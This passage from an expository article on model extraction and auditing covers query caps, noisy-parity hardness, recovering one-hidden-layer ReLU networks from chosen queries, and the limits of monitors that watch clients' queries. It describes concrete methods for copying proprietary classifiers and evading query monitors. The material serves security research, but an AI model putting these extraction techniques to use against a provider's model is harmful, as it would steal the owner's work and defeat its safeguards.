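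By Hoeffding's inequality, the auditor can estimate the difference between two groups' acceptance rates to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, by sending 1,476 random applications from each group, or 2,952 in all. With a cap of 500, it could send 250 from each, and the guaranteed margin would widen to 12 points (or about 9 with the normal approximation). The auditor could then be unable to show a difference even if the classifier accepted 50% of men and 42% of women. The cap could therefore prevent an auditor from detecting serious discrimination, even though a spammer could still find an email that gets past the filter with few changes.

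The owner could exempt auditors from the cap, but an audit may also give the auditor enough information to make a copy. If the bank used a linear classifier with 64 weights, the 2,952 answers to random queries would be enough to make a copy with an average error of at most 2.2% on the same mix of applicants. If the class had dimension 200,000, a copy made from the same answers would have an average error of about 49% in the worst case. But the bank's classifier is unlikely to be the worst case, so the owner still could not be sure that the auditor had learned only the acceptance rates.

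Ajarra and Basu measure this risk in bits, assuming a finite list of possible classifiers that are all equally likely at the start. If N classifiers are possible before the audit and M still fit the answers afterwards, the audit has leaked log₂(N/M) bits about the classifier's identity. For example, reducing 1,000 possibilities to 20 leaks log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, of the 9.97 needed to identify the classifier. The counting argument for chosen queries uses the same measure.

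To reduce the leak, they propose that the auditor submit one person from each group at a time and receive only a comparison. With two groups, the answer shows whether the classifier favours the first person, favours the second or treats both alike. When it treats both alike, the auditor doesn't learn whether it accepted or rejected them. Averaging the comparisons still gives the difference between the acceptance rates. A comparison has three possible values, so it carries at most 1.58 bits, while two separate labels can carry two. If the labels are independent fair coin tosses, the comparison carries 1.5 bits, only a quarter less than the two labels.

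In experiments with data on criminal defendants, borrowers and students, the method usually estimated the disparity more accurately after 1,000 queries than direct estimation or copying did. It also leaked substantially less than copying, although leakage was measured by the number of individual predictions exposed, not in bits.

The protection depends on which pairs the auditor may submit. Ajarra and Basu note that for a linear classifier without a constant term, an input x and its negative −x get opposite labels, except on the boundary. If the auditor may submit them as a pair, the comparison reveals the label of x. A client posing as an auditor could then run all the binary searches described earlier. Ajarra and Basu suggest that the owner prepare the pool of inputs the auditor chooses from. But an owner with something to hide could leave out the applicants who would reveal it.

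An owner could also falsify its answers during an audit. To counter this, Ajarra and Basu have the auditor replace each pair with many similar ones and accept the most common answer. On a linear classifier for the data on defendants, falsifying answers with a probability of 40% raised the error of the estimated disparity only from 0.019 to 0.021. By their formula, an auditor that wants 100 reliable comparisons has to submit about 85,000 pairs if the rate of falsification is the same and 5% of the similar pairs have a different true answer. A cap of 500 would rule out this check, so the auditor would have to trust the owner's answers.

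## Computational hardness and the monitoring of queries

A client that has bought enough answers still has to compute a classifier from them. This is easy for the spam filter, because linear programming quickly finds weights that fit any set of correct labels. For some other classes, a few hundred random examples determine the target, but computing it from them takes far too long. The owner of such a classifier may not need a low cap on queries, provided that clients can't get anything more useful than random examples.

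### Enough labels, too little time

The standard example is the class of parities, which has VC dimension n. A parity labels an n-bit input by whether a hidden subset of its positions holds an odd or even number of ones. If all the labels are correct, each example gives the client a linear equation modulo 2, and n independent equations determine the subset. A computer can solve 64 such equations almost instantly by elimination, adding equations together until each contains a single unknown.

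Now suppose that the inputs are uniformly random and that the server flips each label with probability ρ = 0.1. When the client adds equations, it also adds their errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that the sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ρ)ˢ. For 32 labels this is 50.04%, barely above chance. Finding the subset from such examples is the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN).

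The labels still contain enough information to identify the subset. A client can try all 2ⁿ subsets and keep the one that disagrees with the fewest labels, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues prove that this exhaustive search needs only on the order of n examples. For n = 64, 260 examples cost less than three cents. The true subset disagrees with about 26 of their labels. Any other subset disagrees with about 130, because two different parities give different labels to exactly half of all inputs. The chance that at least one wrong subset disagrees with 52 labels or fewer is below 0.4%. But there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets, and a computer that checks a billion a second would take 585 years to check them all. Each additional position requires about four more examples and doubles the search time.

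The client can't shorten the search by improving a guess step by step, because an incorrect subset disagrees with half the labels whether it is wrong about one position or thirty. Many noise-tolerant learning methods use only averages over the examples, such as how often a feature occurs together with a label. Blum and colleagues cite a theorem that such methods need either exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones to learn parities.

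Their own algorithm is faster than exhaustive search, taking 2^(O(n/log n)) steps and the same order of examples. It adds up few enough examples that the sum of their labels still carries some information. For n = 64, the client can divide the positions into four blocks of 16. It groups its examples by the contents of the last block and, within each group, adds one example to all the others, which turns their last block into zeros. It then does the same for the third block and the second. Each remaining input is a sum of eight examples and has ones only in the first block. If the client starts with 262,144 examples, there is about a 63% chance that one of these inputs has a single 1, in position 1. The sum of that input's eight labels is then a vote on whether position 1 belongs to the subset, and it is right 58% of the time. With about 620 such votes for each position, the client finds the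 whole subset with 99% probability.

The client can reuse its examples for every position, so it needs about 260 million in all. The computation takes around a minute, but the labels cost $26,000. Wider blocks would require more examples before two examples matched, while more blocks would mean longer sums and less reliable votes. Balancing the width of the blocks against their number gives the exponent n/log n.

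Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2026) describe this as the best known time bound. With only polynomially many examples, the best bound they give is 2^(O(n/log log n)). In *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) reach the same two bounds for the related task of proving that no parity fits a set of random labels much better than chance.

All these bounds describe how the work grows, but 64 positions are too few to protect anything. A client with 260 examples can pick 64 of them at random, solve the equations as if every label were correct, and test the result on the rest. It picks 64 correct labels about once in 2,400 attempts, but some sets of equations are not independent, so it needs about 8,000 attempts, which take less than a second. With 1,000 positions and 3,700 examples, the same method needs about 10⁵⁴ attempts.

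Prior knowledge can remove even that protection. If the client knows that the subset contains only three of the 1,000 positions, there are 166 million candidates, and 130 examples are enough to identify the right one. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* develops methods for finding such small subsets when few labels are wrong.

### Comparing inputs that differ in one bit

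A client that chooses its queries can test each position separately instead of searching. In the method Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe, the client sends a random input, then the same input with bit i flipped. If both labels are correct, they differ exactly when position i belongs to the subset. The comparison is also right if both labels are wrong, so for ρ = 0.1 it is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The client repeats the test with new random inputs and takes the majority result.

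The table shows a run with three positions, where the hidden subset is positions 1 and 3. The server falsified the two answers in bold.

| Bit reversed | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 011 odd, 111 even | 000 even, 100 odd | 010 even, 110 odd | different |
| 2 | 001 odd, 011 odd | 100 odd, 110 **even** | 101 even, 111 even | same |
| 3 | 010 **odd**, 011 odd | 100 odd, 101 even | 110 odd, 111 even | different |

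Each false answer spoils one comparison, but the majorities still give positions 1 and 3.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the client finds all n positions with probability at least 1 − δ if it uses 2·ln(n/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)⁴ pairs per position, so the total number of queries grows like n·log n. For 64 positions and δ = 0.01, the client needs 5,504 queries, which cost 55 cents. The method also works if the server always gives the same input the same answer, right or wrong, because each pair uses new inputs.

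The next table compares the methods for ρ = 0.1. Depending on the method, a step means checking one subset, adding two examples together, trying once to solve the equations, or making one comparison.

| Method | Queries, 64 positions | Steps | Queries, 1,000 positions | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 260 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3,700 | 10³⁰¹ |
| Adding examples in blocks | 260 million | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁸ | 3 × 10⁶¹ |
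| Guessing which labels are correct | 260 | 8,000 | 3,700 | 2 × 10⁵⁴ |
| Comparing chosen pairs | 5,504 | 2,752 | 114,000 | 57,000 |

With 1,000 positions, a client that receives random examples has enough information after spending 37 cents but can't do the computation needed to use it. A client that chooses its queries pays $11.40 and needs almost no computation. Choosing queries reduced the number of labels needed for the linear filter, but here it takes about thirty times as many labels as exhaustive search and reduces computation instead.

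### Shallow and deep networks

Choosing queries also makes some neural networks easy to copy, if the server returns the network's numerical output. In a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units, unit i computes Aᵢ·x and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then outputs the sum of the units' results, weighted by wᵢ. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues present a 2019 method by Milli, Schmidt, Dragan and Hardt that recovers such a network if the vectors Aᵢ, scaled to length 1, are linearly independent and no two point in nearly the same direction.

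The method searches for kinks, the points where some unit switches on or off. Along a straight line through the space of inputs, the output changes at a constant rate between kinks, so the client can find a kink with a binary search that compares slopes instead of labels. The client then compares the gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each feature) just before and just after the kink. All the other units contribute equally to both, so the difference is wᵢAᵢ, up to its sign. For example, a gradient change of (1.8, 2.4) has length 3, so the unit's output weight is 3 or −3, and its direction is (0.6, 0.8) or the opposite. To determine the signs, the client sends an input perpendicular to all the other units' directions, and then the negative of that input. Only this unit can switch on, and it does so for just one of the two inputs.

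The method takes on the order of h·log(h/c) queries, where c measures how far apart the directions are. This assumes that the server returns gradients to explain its predictions, so each gradient takes one query. A client that sees only the output needs 65 queries to measure one gradient with 64 features.

*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) removes the conditions on the directions. In polynomial time, a client can build a copy of any network with one hidden layer, with mean squared error at most ε on normally distributed inputs. The paper also cites lower bounds which suggest that, like noisy parities, these networks are much harder to learn from random examples. Later work extended the approach to two hidden layers under further assumptions.

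Some deeper networks resist chosen queries too. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that a ReLU network with few layers can compute a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key. No efficient program without the key can distinguish the function from a truly random one, even if it chooses every query. If the key has 128 bits and each answer is one bit, about 140 answers normally determine the key, since the chance that any wrong key fits them all is roughly 2⁻¹². But no efficient client can turn those answers into a copy that predicts unseen labels noticeably better than chance, because such a copy would distinguish the function from a random one.

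The owner of this network could sell millions of answers without a cap. The network must be designed carefully, however, because a client can send fractions where the function expects whole numbers and look for kinks in the output. According to Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, a careful design leaks nothing extra from these inputs. The result also rests on the unproven assumption that pseudorandom functions exist, though cryptographers routinely rely on it.

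The result concerns networks built to be hard to copy. It rules out an efficient method that copies every network of a given depth, but a company's spam filter is not necessarily one of the hard ones. A pseudorandom function would make a useless spam filter, because changing one word in an email could change the label unpredictably. A trained filter is useful because similar emails usually get the same label, and a client can use that regularity to copy it. The company could add a pseudorandom part that affected only inputs unlike any real email. A client would then be unable to copy the filter on those inputs, but could still copy its behavior on real email.

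### Watching the queries

For a class that is hard to learn only from random examples, the owner has to stop clients from choosing revealing queries. Many defences, including that of Chen and colleagues, try to do this by watching what clients send. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, gives a general description of defences that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. He defines two properties that such a monitor should have:

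- **Completeness:** honest clients can use the model freely.
- **Soundness:** the monitor catches clients that are trying to extract the model and stops them before they succeed.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A server that answers everyone is complete, and a server that answers nobody is sound.

Together, completeness and soundness would give security for a class that is hard to learn from random examples. If honest clients send random inputs, a complete monitor has to answer anyone who does the same, including a rival who wants a copy. If an efficient client could build a copy from those answers, the same procedure would learn the class efficiently from random examples, which contradicts the assumed hardness. A sound monitor stops a client that sends other kinds of queries to learn more. The argument needs average-case hardness, meaning that a typical target, not only the worst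 one, is hard to learn.

For noisy parities on 1,000 bits, a monitor could cut off any client that sends two inputs differing in exactly one bit. This would stop the comparison of such pairs and practically never affect an honest client, since two random inputs differ in exactly one bit with probability 1,000/2¹⁰⁰⁰. But soundness requires the monitor to stop every efficient attack, including those that the owner has not thought of.

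Completeness is harder to achieve with real mail, because a newsletter editor who sends a draft, replaces one word and sends it again produces the same pattern as a client comparing pairs. If the monitor tolerates similar emails to avoid locking out the editor, it misses some attacks. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study this trade-off for defences that remember earlier queries, and derive upper limits on how many attacks they can detect. When extractors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most blocked clients are honest. If 10 of 10,000 clients are extractors, a monitor that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others blocks about 100 honest clients.

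Computational hardness does not protect the company's linear filter, because a client can learn the filter efficiently from random examples. Even with a perfect monitor, the company would need a cap, though it could set a higher one.

### A limit on efficient monitors

Karchmer proved that, if learning parity with noise is hard, no polynomial-time monitor with a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute. This hardness assumption is stronger than the absence of a polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy parities, but the algorithm of Blum and colleagues is too slow to contradict it. Computational hardness puts the model's owner at a disadvantage here because the monitor's computing power is limited too.

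Nobody has proved the assumption. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026), Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues call it foundational in cryptography. They say a central open question is whether the hardness of typical instances follows from the hardness of the worst ones, as it does for a related problem called learning with errors. Long-standing hardness assumptions can fail. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem with n variables takes time exponential in n. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, mentions new attacks that use OpenAI's result against one family of cryptographic problems.

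Neither refutation directly yields a faster method for noisy parities. Each noisy equation involves about n/2 unknowns, so writing n of them as a 3-SAT formula in the obvious way takes on the order of n² variables, and the new time bound could then exceed 2ⁿ. There may be no practical effect either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. A fast algorithm for noisy parities would remove the support for Karchmer's theorem, but it would not show that a complete and sound monitor exists. Owners could also no longer cite noisy parities as an example of a class that random examples don't reveal.

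The theorem concerns monitors that watch queries, so it does not rule out defences that falsify answers or limit the number of queries. An attack that evades every efficient monitor may need polynomially many queries, which could mean 500 or 50 million, so a cap might still stop it. The theorem also does not imply that every attacker will evade a monitor. A company may catch most of the clients that actually try to copy its model, even though it can't prove that it would catch them all.

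The theorem covers only targets that a small decision tree can compute, and a network that computes a pseudorandom function needs no monitor in any case. Karchmer also extends the underlying attack to a wider range of distributions with independent features, but there it works only for classifiers that depend on a logarithmic number of features. The words in real emails are not independent, so monitoring ordinary mail may be a different problem.

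An owner can also give up some completeness. The company could refuse constructed vectors and classify only messages that have arrived in a customer's mailbox. This would make it harder to send revealing inputs, though a client could still email itself. The newsletter editor, who wants to check drafts before anyone receives them, would need another service.
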